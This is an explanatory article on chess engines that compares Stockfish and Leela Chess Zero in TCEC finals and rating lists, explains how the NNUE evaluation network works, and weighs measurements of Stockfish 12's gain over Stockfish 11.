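The result for season 15 comes from the Chessprogramming wiki, and the others come from the Leela Chess Zero project's record of the championship. The margins of error for seasons 15 and 24 are calculated from the scores. The project's record gives seasons 24 and 25 the same margin, although season 24 had many more draws. All the margins are probably somewhat too wide. TCEC has the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, and when an opening is so lopsided that White wins both games, the two results cancel out. The total score therefore varies less than the usual formula assumes.

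Even so, a single final of 100 games is weak evidence of which engine is stronger. None of the first five finals in the table shows a difference that is significant at the 95% level. The eight finals from season 18 on do show one when combined. Stockfish scored 436.5 out of 800 in them, which corresponds to a lead of about 32 rating points, plus or minus 14. This average covers four years of changing versions and gives a fair idea of the usual gap under TCEC's conditions.

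Stockfish changed to NNUE between seasons 18 and 19. Its lead over Leela in the finals rose from 25 points to 32, then fell to 21 in season 20. NNUE may still have made Stockfish much stronger, because Leela had changed as well. Leela used the same four V100 cards throughout, but it played season 18 with version 0.25.1, season 19 with a release candidate of 0.26.3 and season 20 with a development version of 0.27, each with a different network. The change in the lead is therefore Stockfish's gain minus Leela's. For example, if Leela improved by 40 points between seasons 18 and 19, a rise of 7 in the lead means that Stockfish improved by 47.

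The combined margin of error for the change from season 18 to season 19 is 56 points, so Stockfish may have gained anywhere from 49 points fewer than Leela to 63 points more. The lead moved much further between seasons 17 and 18, by 43 points in Stockfish's favour, before NNUE replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. Even that change could be due to chance.

Draws also became more common, rising from 61 in season 18 to 73 in season 19 and 78 in season 20, which pulls the score towards 50%. Stockfish won 59% of the decisive games in season 18, 67% in season 19 and 64% in season 20. These shares hint at improvement, but each match had only 22 to 39 decisive games. Still, given the results of the finals, Stockfish cannot have gained 100 points under TCEC's conditions in the summer of 2020 while Leela stayed at the same strength. Either Leela also gained a good deal, or the new network helped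 Stockfish less in these long games on powerful hardware than in fast ones.

### Did Leela raise the top of the SSDF list?

SSDF's lists are useful because Leela and Stockfish both played many other opponents on fixed machines. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) includes two versions of Leela and several of Stockfish. Leela ran on an RTX 3060 Ti and Stockfish on an eight-core processor.

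| Engine | Rating | 95% margin | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lc0 0.28.2, network 611213 | 3591 | +48 −43 | 280 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3577 | +37 −34 | 440 |
| Lc0 0.26.3, network 67362 | 3572 | +29 −27 | 680 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3537 | +36 −34 | 450 |

Without Leela, the top rating in this edition would have been 14 points lower. The combined margin of error for that gap is about 57 points, so the order of the first three engines could easily be due to chance. The two versions of Leela also finished almost level with Stockfish in direct play, scoring 61 points to 59 over three 40-game matches, two against Stockfish 13 and one against Stockfish 12.

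The newer Leela was 54 points ahead of Stockfish 11, the last version with only a hand-written evaluation. That lead is slightly smaller than the combined margin of error of about 56. The older Leela was 35 points ahead, also within the margin. Leela therefore probably had a moderate advantage over Stockfish 11 on this pair of machines, but by the time SSDF tested Leela, Stockfish had a network too. The association's top rating had already risen with Stockfish 12 in 2020, before Leela was on the list, so Leela did not contribute to that rise.

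In other editions, Leela led by 8 points in July 2021 and by one point over Stockfish 15 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022). In *SSDF Rating List 23-05-24*, Sandin (2023) announced the first rating above 3600. Lc0 0.29.0 was rated 3610, 40 points ahead of Stockfish 15. That rating came from 287 games, only seven of them against Stockfish 15. Most of the others were against much weaker engines, including 80 against Wasp 5.5, then rated 3378.

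Earlier versions of Leela had also entered the list with high ratings that later fell. Lc0 0.28.2 was rated 3591 after 280 games and 3571 after 780, by which time it was level with its predecessor. Part of that fall came from a shift in the whole calculation, which also lowered Stockfish 11 from 3537 to 3529 even though it played no games between the two editions of the list. Relative to Stockfish 11, Lc0 0.28.2 lost 12 points.

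Leela therefore entered the SSDF list level with the best CPU engines. Any argument that it raised the top level of engine play has to rest on TCEC in 2019 and early 2020, when it won two finals before Stockfish had a neural network. Those wins were narrow and depended on hardware that few rating-list testers owned.

### Leela in 2025 and 2026

From 2022 the project replaced AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer, the design used in large language models. A single transformer layer can combine information from any two squares of the board, not only neighbouring ones. Leela came within four points of Stockfish in the finals of seasons 24 and 25, but not in season 26.

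Recent results depend heavily on the test conditions. In November 2025 Ed Schröder, who writes the engine Rebel, ran 3,000 games between Leela 0.32 and Stockfish 17.1, with 10 seconds for 40 moves. *AI Rating List* reports that Leela won 520, lost 354 and drew 2,126, a lead of about 19 points with a margin of 7. Schröder declared it the new number one on his list. Leela used a whole RTX 4080 SUPER graphics card, while Stockfish used a single core of a 16-core Ryzen 9 processor (Schröder, 2025, *STC Rating List November 20, 2025*). In *Further testing Leela-0.32* (2025), another forum member objected that Leela would have no chance against Stockfish on all 16 cores. Schröder replied that he had only one graphics card to offer Leela, so one core seemed the proper match.

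Leela ranked lower in a list based on slower games from the same year. Chess Engines Diary (2025) gave each engine three minutes a game plus three seconds a move. In its August edition, Lc0 0.31.0 was ninth at 3701 after 654 games, and Stockfish was first at 3760. The table does not list the graphics card, so it cannot show how much of the 59-point gap was due to hardware.

TCEC has given Leela far more computing power. From season 28 on, its machine has eight RTX 5090 graphics cards, and CPU engines can use up to 512 threads, as Schröder (2026) notes in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*. By then, Stockfish had beaten Leela in six consecutive finals.

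According to Uski in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, by 2026 Leela had dropped to fifth place in the Chess.com championship, another contest between engines, and had lost badly to PlentyChess. PlentyChess runs on an ordinary processor. When Uski asked about another of Leela's low placings in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, the engine programmer Andrew Grant answered that the Chess.com event had used an improper build of Leela. He said the organisers had corrected it and were going to replay the event.

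## How does NNUE work, and why can an ordinary processor run it?

NNUE replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation but kept its alpha-beta search. It runs fast on an ordinary processor because nearly all its weights (the adjustable numbers) are in the first layer, whose result changes so little from one position to the next that most of it can be reused. The remaining layers multiply small whole numbers, and a modern processor can do 32 of these multiplications at a time. Even so, the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish examined per second.

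### A design from shogi

The design comes from Yu Nasu's *EUNN* (2018), a short paper on computer shogi. The title stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", and NNUE is EUNN spelled backwards.

Shogi programs of the time already learned their evaluations from examples. The usual method gave a weight to every arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. After a move, a program only had to subtract the weights that involved the moved piece's old square and add those for its new one. But an arrangement always contributed the same amount, even if it was strong in one position and useless in another.

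Nasu wanted a network that could make such distinctions without slowing the search, and chose layer sizes that would let the program examine as many positions per second as it did with the older sum. Other shogi programmers had tried image-style networks on graphics cards, but Nasu knew of none that had matched the top programs, except AlphaZero on its special hardware. The paper contains no experiments. It accompanied an entry in that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, and Nasu referred readers to the results there.

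Shogi programmers had already combined NNUE with a search based on Stockfish's, which made it easier to bring the network to chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes how this happened. In June 2019 Motohiro Isozaki, who writes the shogi engine YaneuraOu, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. That year Hisayori Noda, known online as nodchip, built NNUE into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. Noda's version became widely known after Henk Drost promoted it on a chess programming forum in May 2020, and by July volunteers had trained networks that beat ordinary Stockfish.

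### What goes in

The network has two sets of inputs, one for each king. Each input represents a combination of that king's square and another piece's type and square, such as "White's king on e1 and a white knight on b1". The input is 1 if the position contains that combination and 0 otherwise.

The king can stand on 64 squares. There are ten types of other piece (pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen, for each side), and each can stand on 64 squares, which gives 640 possibilities. The 2020 network had one more, so the count for each king was

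$$64 \times (10 \times 64 + 1) = 64 \times 641 = 41{,}024$$

The extra one came from shogi, where players can return captured pieces to the board. In one of the July 2020 messages collected in Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), Noda described it as marking a captured piece, but it had no use in chess, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, leaves it out and counts 40,960. Other inputs can never be 1 either, because they put a pawn on the first or last rank or a piece on the king's own square. Including the shogi inputs, 2,720 inputs for each king are always 0. Keeping them makes the numbering simpler and doesn't slow the program, which skips every input that is 0. At most 30 inputs for each king are 1 at once, because a full board has only 30 pieces besides the kings.

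A program could describe the same pieces with 768 inputs, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. NNUE's much longer list lets the first layer value a piece differently depending on where the king is. A pawn on g2 shelters a king on g1 but not a king on c1, and the network has separate weights for the two cases. Klein suggests that the emphasis on the king comes from shogi, where attacks on it are especially dangerous, and notes that nobody has a satisfying theoretical explanation of why it works so well in chess.

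The program describes the position once from White's side and once from Black's, swapping "own" and "enemy" and turning the board round, so that both sets of inputs can use the same weights. The 2020 network rotated the board by 180 degrees, a method also taken from shogi, whose starting position looks the same after half a turn. In chess, this rotation moves Black's king from e8 to d1 instead of e1, so the network used different weights for the two kings on their starting squares. Reflecting the board from top to bottom would have avoided this.

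### From inputs to a score

The first layer turns each king's 41,024 inputs into 256 numbers. The program joins the two groups of numbers, starting with the group for the player about to move, so that the evaluation can reflect whose turn it is. Three small layers then reduce the 512 numbers to a single evaluation.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 (shared) |
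| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

Each layer before the output clips its results, setting negative values to 0 and values above a fixed maximum to that maximum. Without clipping, the four layers would amount to a single sum, with the weakness that Nasu saw in the older shogi evaluations. With clipping, a group of pieces may push a value above zero in one position but leave it below zero in another, where the value is set to 0 and has no effect on the later layers.

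Unlike the inputs to AlphaZero's network, these inputs do not record castling rights, earlier positions or whether a pawn has just advanced two squares and can be captured en passant. cp4space points out that this matters less than it might seem, because the network only supplies an approximate score at the end of a deep search. The search follows the rules exactly. Stockfish also moves the score towards zero as the count for the 50-move draw rule rises.

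### Updating after a move

Each input has a column of 256 weights. To compute one king's 256 numbers from scratch, the program starts with 256 constants and adds the columns of all inputs that are 1:

$$v = b + \sum_{j:\,x_j = 1} w_j$$

Here $v$ is the list of 256 results, $b$ is the list of constants, $x_j$ is input number $j$ and $w_j$ is its column. In the starting position, computing $v$ uses 30 columns for each king.

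Now let White move the knight from b1 to c3, Klein's example of a quiet move. Two inputs change in each set:

| Set | Switches from 1 to 0 | Switches from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| White's king on e1 | own knight on b1 | own knight on c3 |
| Black's king on e8 | enemy knight on b1 | enemy knight on c3 |

The other 29 pieces contribute the same columns as before. The program can keep the old sum and correct it:

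$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{b1}} + w_{\text{c3}}$$

With invented weights, and only three of the 256 numbers for White's king, the calculation looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 40 | −12 | 95 |
| Subtract the column for b1 | −7 | +3 | −20 |
| Add the column for c3 | +12 | +5 | +31 |
| After the move | 45 | −4 | 106 |

The program stores these sums before clipping them. If it had stored the −12 as 0, the update would have produced 8 instead of −4.

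The knight move requires subtracting a total of two columns and adding two across both sets, which takes 1,024 small sums. Starting again from the constants would take 60 columns and 15,360 sums, 15 times as many. Multiplying out every input, including zeros, would take about 21 million multiplications. A capture changes three inputs in each set because the captured piece also disappears. Updating saves less work as pieces leave the board. With 12 pieces left besides the kings, a quiet move still takes four columns, compared with 24 for a fresh start.

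Stockfish's developers later measured how much the incremental update helped the whole engine by switching it off in a version from August 2023, which had a different network. Speed fell from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and the engine lost about 68 rating points, give or take 10. The slowdown was much smaller than 15-fold because the engine also spends time on the later layers and the search, which the update does not speed up.

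Noda explained that the later layers cannot use the method because a single move may change most of the 512 numbers that enter the second layer, leaving little to reuse. The program therefore recomputes these layers for every evaluation, which takes 17,440 multiplications. AlphaZero's network needed about 80,000 times as many.

### When a king moves

If White's king moves from e1 to f1, every input that was 1 in White's set becomes 0, because each included a king on e1, and an equal number with a king on f1 become 1. Correcting the old sum would mean subtracting up to 30 columns and adding up to 30 others, so the program instead starts again from the constants and adds only the columns for the new inputs.

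Black's set does not need rebuilding, because Nasu's "HalfKP" design pairs pieces only with the king of the side whose view the set represents, so White's king does not appear in Black's set. A quiet king move should therefore require up to 30 column updates in one set and none in the other, about seven times as many as a knight move. Castling also requires two updates in the opponent's set because the rook moves.

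The design works because kings seldom move while the board is full. They move often in endgames, but by then there are few columns to add. With six other pieces on the board, rebuilding a king's set takes six columns, two more than a quiet move by another piece requires.

### Small whole numbers

General-purpose neural network programs usually calculate with decimal fractions. NNUE uses whole numbers with few binary digits, or bits, because a processor can process many of them with one instruction. The first layer's weights have 16 bits, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767, and the later weights have 8 bits, enough for 256 values.

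Nasu chose the network's operations to suit particular processor instructions. One of them, VPADDW, adds two lists of 16-bit numbers. On a processor that handles 256 bits at once, each list has 16 entries, so the program can add a column of 256 weights with 16 instructions. The knight move takes 64 instructions instead of 1,024 separate sums.

For the later layers, the VPMADDUBSW instruction multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds neighbouring products together. The 17,440 multiplications therefore take 545 of these instructions, plus some more to add up the results.

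Clipping keeps the numbers small enough to fit into 8 bits. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes an account of the steps by Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another version of Stockfish. The program clips the first layer's results to the range from 0 to 127. In each of the next two layers, it divides the sums by 64 and clips them again. For example, a sum of 5,000 becomes 78, while 10,000 would become 156 and is clipped to 127. Finally, the program divides the output by 16 to get the evaluation. Rounding loses some precision, but a deep search can benefit more from a rough score computed quickly than from an exact one that takes longer.

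A graphics card would not help, even though it can do far more multiplications a second than an ordinary processor. Alpha-beta search uses each score to decide which moves it can skip, so it needs the score of one position before it can choose the next, but graphics cards work best on large batches of positions. For a network this small, sending one position to the card and waiting for the score would take longer than computing it on the processor. The Stockfish project therefore kept version 12 running on ordinary processors only.

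### Learning from Stockfish's searches

Noda's training method started with games that Stockfish played against itself. Each search went to a fixed depth or examined a fixed number of positions. For every position, the program recorded the search's recommended move and score, and the final result of the game. The training procedure then adjusted the network's weights until its output, without any search, came close to the search's score and predicted the result. According to the Stockfish project's announcement of the merge, the training data consisted of millions of positions evaluated by searches of moderate depth.

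Suppose White's bishop has just captured a pawn on a7, and Black can trap it by advancing a pawn to b6. By a count of material, White is a pawn ahead. Searching several moves ahead shows that Black wins the bishop, which gives a score of perhaps two pawns in Black's favour. A network that learns from enough positions like this can give the trapped bishop a low score straight away, so its evaluation already includes part of what a search would show.

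The network could therefore become better than the evaluation it had learned from. The hand-written evaluation needed a search to find the trapped bishop, but the network could detect it at the end of a line, where there was no time to search further. Stockfish then ran its full search using these better scores. Training the network on searches eight turns deep is not equivalent to adding eight turns to that full search, because the network only approximates the results of those searches and makes mistakes on unfamiliar positions.

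The training target changed within days of the merge. On 10 August 2020 the volunteer Sergio Vieri supplied a new default network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200810-0529* (2020) describes it as the first trained on the score of the search. Earlier networks were trained on the evaluation of the last position in the search's main line. The two numbers are often nearly the same, because alpha-beta search passes that evaluation back up to the position where the search began.

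Developers could also repeat the process, using Stockfish with its new network to produce better scores for the next one. The cp4space post presented this as a possibility, and a reader replied that all of Stockfish's networks since the merge had come from this method.

AlphaZero began with only the rules and had to learn from its own games that a queen is worth more than a knight. The scores first used to train NNUE reflected the piece values, king safety terms and pawn rules that Stockfish's programmers had spent years refining. Both programs then improved by learning from searches that evaluated positions better than the network alone. AlphaZero's network also learned which moves to examine, while NNUE only scored positions and Stockfish's existing search still chose the moves.

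Because of the head start and the small network, training NNUE took much less computation than training AlphaZero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, one person or a small group could train a strong NNUE network within a few days, though Klein estimates a few weeks. Most of the computation goes into the searches that produce the scores, since each example takes thousands of evaluations.

### Half the positions for a better judgement

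Stockfish's speed fell from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, according to cp4space. These round figures must be for a machine with many processor cores. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, also reports a halving and puts the new speed at 500 times Leela's, while cp4space's figures imply 1,250 times. The ratios differ because Leela's speed varies so much with the network and graphics card.

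When each further turn multiplies the number of positions by a little under 2, an engine with half the speed stops only slightly more than one turn earlier, but this still weakens its play. In an older test by Stockfish's developers, a copy with a minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds a move lost by 218 rating points to one with eight times as much thinking time. Eight times is three doublings, so each doubling added about 73 points on average.

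The network had to make up for a loss of roughly that size before it could make Stockfish any stronger. Tests at the merge showed a net gain of about 90 points. Searching one turn deeper helps when a combination lies just beyond the end of the search, but it does little for a badly placed bishop or a weak pawn that may take 30 moves to lose the game. A better evaluation can help with those weaknesses at once.

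Stockfish's developers warned in August 2020 that NNUE's gain over the hand-written evaluation varied with the hardware. This is probably because older processors handle fewer numbers per instruction, which slows the network more than it slows a hand-written evaluation.

### The hybrid of August 2020

On the day of the merge, the developers brought the hand-written evaluation back for some positions. To save time, the change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), used the network only when material was fairly balanced. The hand-written evaluation was faster on most computers, especially in lopsided positions, where it could stop before calculating all its terms. In *Stockfish NNUE Questions* (2020), a forum discussion later that month, one participant said the engine switched at a difference of about 2.5 pawns.

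An alpha-beta search looks at many positions in which one side has just lost a piece for nothing, and it usually needs only a rough score to reject them. If White is a rook ahead, the difference between 480 and 530 centipawns will rarely change the chosen move, so the engine can use a quicker, rougher evaluation and spend the time saved on positions where the two sides are close.

The developers tested the hybrid against the version that used the network everywhere:

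| Time for each player | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 3,168 | 560 | 400 | 2,208 | 18 |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 a move | 3,200 | 287 | 183 | 2,730 | 11 |

The gains, calculated from the scores, have margins of error of about 7 and 5 points. The gains themselves are probably somewhat too high, because Fishtest, where volunteers test changes to Stockfish, ends this kind of test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so a lucky run can end it early. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a speed increase of up to 10% and a gain of 20 points.

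At first users had to switch the network on. Later in August the developers made the hybrid the default and built the network into the program file so users would not have to download it separately. Stockfish 12 therefore contained both evaluations, and its rating measures the two together.

### What endgame tables added

The better an engine plays endings with few pieces on its own, the less it gains from endgame tablebases, so that gain can be used to test its endgame play. Stockfish's developers compared versions of the engine with and without tablebases for up to six pieces, including kings. Each player had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds a move. The measured gains have margins of error of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

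| Stockfish version | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the tables (Elo) | 15.8 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

The gain from the tables fell by 8.6 points between versions 11 and 12, a drop of more than half and far outside the combined margin of about 2. The network had probably learned a good part of what the tables contain, or had learned to judge the positions that lead into these endings. General improvement does not explain the drop, since the developers had made Stockfish much stronger between versions 8 and 11 without reducing the value of the tables.

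In an ending of queen against rook, the difference in material was large enough that the hybrid used its hand-written evaluation instead of the network. The network would have helped in closer endings, such as a rook and two pawns against a rook, or earlier in the game, when a player must decide whether to exchange into one of them.

But the gain from the tablebases depends on more than the network's knowledge. It rose by 3.9 points from version 12 to 13, more than chance would easily explain, and the developers had also adjusted the search for version 12. By version 17.1 there was almost no gain left. Uski, in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, quotes 1.3 points from 50,000 games, with a margin of error of 1.5.

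Most of NNUE's improvement must have come from positions with more pieces than these small endings have. Even perfect information about these endings had added only about 16 points to Stockfish 11, while the network added about 90 in the tests at the merge.

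## How large was the jump from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12?

In most fast tests, Stockfish 12 was 110 to 130 rating points stronger than Stockfish 11. The gain was smaller in slower games, down to 18 points on the SSDF list. The network accounts for about 90 points of the gain in fast games, and other improvements account for the rest. The gain shrinks in slower games mainly because strong engines draw more often when they have more time per move. The rating program and chance probably explain much of the remaining difference, though some testers suspected that the network benefited too little from extra time.

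### The network and the release

When Stockfish's developers merged the network in August 2020, they measured its effect alone by playing two copies of the same program against each other on Fishtest, one with the network and one with the hand-written evaluation. At 10+0.1 on one thread, the copy with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63.0%, or a lead of 92.8 Elo points. At 20+0.2 on eight threads, it won 12,756, lost 2,677 and drew 24,567, a lead of 89.5 points.

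Stockfish 12 came out four weeks later. Besides the network, it included the ordinary improvements that the developers had made since Stockfish 11, and they had adjusted the search to suit the new evaluation. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, a forum thread that daniel71 (2020) opened on release day, Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team reported that version 12 examined 76% as many positions a second as version 11 but searched 0.23 of a turn deeper on average. Henk Drost explained that the developers had made the search discard more moves early because the network's scores were reliable enough to allow it.

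Fishtest also ran progression tests, which compare the strength of development versions with that of the last release. Doggers used these tests in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* to put the gain of the whole release at about 130 Elo points. Doggers added that Stockfish with the network performed about as well as Leela on Chess.com's machines, but that result does not measure its lead over Stockfish 11.

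The individual gains add up to roughly the same total. Jouni Uski, a regular tester on the forum, had measured the last versions before the network at 25 to 30 points ahead of Stockfish 11 in 200-game matches. The network added about 90 points, and using the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions added another 11 to 18, for a total of 126 to 138. The close agreement is partly luck, since a 200-game match has a margin of error of about 30 points and gains from separate matches do not add exactly.

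Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess engine Rebel, found a similar split in a test without games. Each engine had one second for each of 40,000 positions and earned points for the move it chose. Stockfish 11 earned 81.1% of the available points, an earlier build with a network earned 84.4%, and Stockfish 12 earned 85.4%. The earlier build therefore had about three-quarters of the improvement, though these points do not translate directly into Elo.

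### The measurements

To measure the whole release, Kaufman ran a direct match between Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11 under CCRL's blitz conditions. Stockfish 12 won 180 games, lost 19 and drew 301, a lead of 116 Elo points. He warned that games against unrelated engines might give a different result.

CEGT's lists use such a mixed field. On 20 September 2020, Schüle gave Stockfish 12 a rating of 3544 at 40/20 on one processor. In October, Schüle reported a gain of 108 points over Stockfish 11 at 40/4. Schüle also reported a gain of 75 points for a build of 24 August at 25 minutes plus 8 seconds a move, presumably over Stockfish 11 as well.

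The tester fastgm publishes the FGRL lists, which cover several time controls. Stockfish 12 gained 66 points over Stockfish 11 in the fastest games (*FGRL rating list, 60 sec + 0.6 sec*, fastgm, 2020), 75 points in *FGRL rating list, 10 min + 6 sec* (fastgm, 2020) and 51 points in *FGRL rating list, 60 min + 15 sec* (fastgm).

CCRL's slower list gave some of the smallest gains. On four threads, it rated Stockfish 12 at 3516 and Stockfish 11 at 3481 in the 7 November edition, which Banks (2020) posted in *Stockfish 12 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15*. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* rated Stockfish 12 at 3555 and Stockfish 11 at 3537. The remaining figures, for CCRL and CEGT 40/20, come from Kaufman's October comparison of the lists.

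| Test | Time control | Threads | Opponents | Openings | Games | Gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishtest, network alone | 10+0.1 | 1 | Same program without the network | — | 60,000 | 92.8 | ±2.1 |
| Fishtest, network alone | 20+0.2 | 8 | Same program without the network | — | 40,000 | 89.5 | ±2.0 |
| Fishtest, whole release | 60+0.6 or 30+0.3 | 1 or 8 | Stockfish 11 | — | 40,000 | about 130 | — |
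| Kaufman's match | 2 min + 1 s | 1 | Stockfish 11 | Low-draw book | 500 | 116 | ±18 |
| CCRL blitz, October 2020 | 40/2 | 1 | Mixed field | — | — | about 110 | — |
| CEGT 40/4 | 40/4 | 1 | Mixed field | — | 2,100 | 108 | — |
| CEGT 40/20 | 40/20 | 1 | Mixed field | — | 1,003 | about 95 | — |
| CEGT, August build | 25 min + 8 s | — | Mixed field | — | 1,600 | 75 | — |
| FGRL | 60 s + 0.6 s | — | Mixed field | — | — | 66 | — |
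| FGRL | 10 min + 6 s | — | Mixed field | — | — | 75 | — |
| FGRL | 60 min + 15 s | — | Mixed field | — | — | 51 | — |
| CCRL 40/15, October 2020 | 40/15 | 1 | Leading engines | Top10SuperGM2020, 8 moves | — | 44 | — |
| CCRL 40/15, October 2020 | 40/15 | 4 | Leading engines | TWIC2018, 8 moves | — | 40 | — |
| CCRL 40/15, November 2020 | 40/15 | 4 | Leading engines | TWIC2018, 8 moves | 544 | 35 | ±31 |
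| SSDF, May 2022 | 40 moves in 2 h, then 20 an hour | 8 cores | Mixed field | Varied by engine | 560 | 18 | ±46 |

A dash means that the testers' announcement did not include the figure. For the rating lists, the number of games includes only those played by the newer version. The margins for Kaufman's match, CCRL and SSDF are calculated from the published results. For Fishtest's progression tests, the developers ran 40,000 games at 60+0.6 on one core and at 30+0.3 on eight, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Doggers gave a single figure for both sets of conditions.

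Comparing ratings from different editions of the SSDF list would give misleading gains. SSDF rated Stockfish 11 at 3558 in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2020-07-11* (2020), so Stockfish 12's 3555 in another edition would appear to be a loss of three points.

The number of processors matters too. CEGT rated Stockfish 11 at 3515 in June 2020, only 29 points below the new version's 3544, but the Stockfish 11 entry probably ran on several processors. Kaufman's figure of 95 points implies a rating of about 3449 for Stockfish 11 on one processor.

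### Kaufman's question to CCRL

Kaufman raised the disagreement between the lists with CCRL's tester, Banks (2020), in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (17th October 2020)*. He thought CCRL's gains of 44 and 40 points were very small compared with CEGT's 95. He knew that CCRL's rating program, Bayeselo, pulls ratings closer together, but estimated that the gains would still be only about 50 points without this effect. He asked whether Stockfish 12 scaled very badly, meaning it benefited too little from longer thinking time, or whether the opponents or opening books were responsible.

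Graham Banks ran all the Stockfish 12 games for the 40/15 list. He said its opponents were the other engines in the top twelve and a couple from just outside it. He took the openings from two collections of games, one for each number of threads, and cut them off after eight moves.

Kaufman asked whether Stockfish 11 had faced similar opponents and openings, since the blitz list showed a gap of 110 points. Banks said that Stockfish 11 had played the top twelve engines of its own time, using books from the same small group he trusted, but he wasn't sure offhand whether the book was exactly the same. The blitz list used different books. Kaufman concluded that the difference did look like a scaling issue, but that confirming this would need data from several sources. He knew of nobody else who had reported such a problem, beyond the usual shrinkage from draws.

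### Chance and the rating program

Chance can explain some of the disagreement. The 35-point gain in CCRL's November edition has a margin of 31, so the true gain on that list could be from 4 to 66 points. CEGT published a margin of ±15 for the August build after 1,600 games, so a gain at 40/20, with 1,003 games for each version, would have a margin of about 25. The gains of 95 and 35 differ by 60 points, and the combined margin is about 40, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

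SSDF's 18-point gain is weaker evidence, because its margin of error of 46 points allows anything from a loss of 28 to a gain of 64, though that still excludes a gain of 110. The same edition rated Stockfish 14 at 3555, level with Stockfish 12, so it could hardly distinguish recent versions of the program.

The measured gains also changed as more games were played. CEGT's 40/4 gain was 98 points after 1,100 games and 108 after 2,100. The four-thread gain was 40 points on 17 October, when Banks listed the test as still running, and later fell to 35. Oliver Brausch, who writes the engine OliThink, reported a larger change, from a 36-point difference after 900 games to 12 points after 4,000. Brausch (2020), in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, therefore did not trust tests of fewer than 2,500 games. By that standard, none of the list results with a published number of games is reliable. CCRL warned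 that early ratings often fluctuate a lot, and Banks (2020), in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (12th September 2020)*, advised readers to consult other lists as well.

Bayeselo shrinks the rating differences implied by the published scores to about five-sixths of what the ordinary Elo formula gives. Stockfish 12 scored 76.0% on four threads, which is 200 points above its average opponent by the ordinary formula, but Bayeselo put it 169 above. Stockfish 11 scored 73.0%, which corresponds to 173 points, and Bayeselo gave 143. Bayeselo models draws differently from the ordinary formula, and its default settings also start from the assumption that engines are close in strength.

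Undoing this shrinkage would raise the gains of 44 and 40 points only slightly, to about 53 and 48, which agrees with Kaufman's estimate of 50. The shrinkage cannot explain why CCRL's blitz list showed a gain more than twice as large, because CCRL uses Bayeselo for that list too.

### More draws, smaller gains

Draws have a much larger effect. Suppose one engine plays four matches of 1,000 games and always wins four games for each one it loses. Only the number of draws changes:

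| Draws | Wins | Losses | Score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 480 | 120 | 68% | 131 |
| 600 | 320 | 80 | 62% | 85 |
| 800 | 160 | 40 | 56% | 42 |
| 900 | 80 | 20 | 53% | 21 |

The lead falls from 131 points to 21, which is almost the whole spread between the measurements of Stockfish 12. For small leads, the relation is roughly

$$D \approx 695 \, d \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

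where $d$ is the share of games that someone wins and $q$ is the stronger engine's share of those. If half as many games are decisive, the rating lead is half as large.

Stockfish's developers measured this effect without changing the evaluation. In tests recorded on their page *Useful data*, a copy of Stockfish with eight threads played a copy with one. It led by 327 Elo points at 10+0.1, where a quarter of the games were draws, but by only 179 at 60+0.6, where 52% were draws. The extra threads were about as effective in the longer games. Compared with giving a single thread eight times as long, they were 83% as effective at the short time control and 82% at the long one. The single-thread copy lost almost every decisive game in both tests, winning only 15 of 2,161 games in the first and 3 of 1,000 in the second.

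The ratio of wins to losses usually rises as games get longer, which partly offsets the effect of more draws on the rating lead. In the two Fishtest results for the network alone, draws rose from 45% to 61%. If the network had kept winning 2.8 games for each loss, its lead would have dropped from 93 Elo points to about 65. It won 4.8 games for each loss, so its lead stayed at almost 90.

Some testers would prefer to leave draws out of ratings. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, expected this to show bigger improvements among the top engines. Kaufman explained that such ratings are called WILO, for wins and losses, and do not shrink with more thinking time. Schröder calculated them for one of his lists, with games at 40/2. Stockfish 12 won 817 of its 873 decisive games and Stockfish 11 won 436 of 577. Their ratings were 3934 and 3649, a gap of 286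 points before rounding, with an error margin of about 86.

The 286-point gap predicts only how the engines divide the decisive games, because it is measured in WILO, so it should not be read as an Elo gap, which predicts the whole score. Also in WILO, the network alone added 181 points in the first Fishtest match and 271 in the second, although its Elo lead was slightly smaller in the second.

### Did the network scale badly?

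Draws are more common in longer games, which makes any improvement look smaller. Kaufman also suspected that the network's advantage itself shrank when both programs had more time. This would happen if a deeper search with the hand-written evaluation could find much of what the network detected at once.

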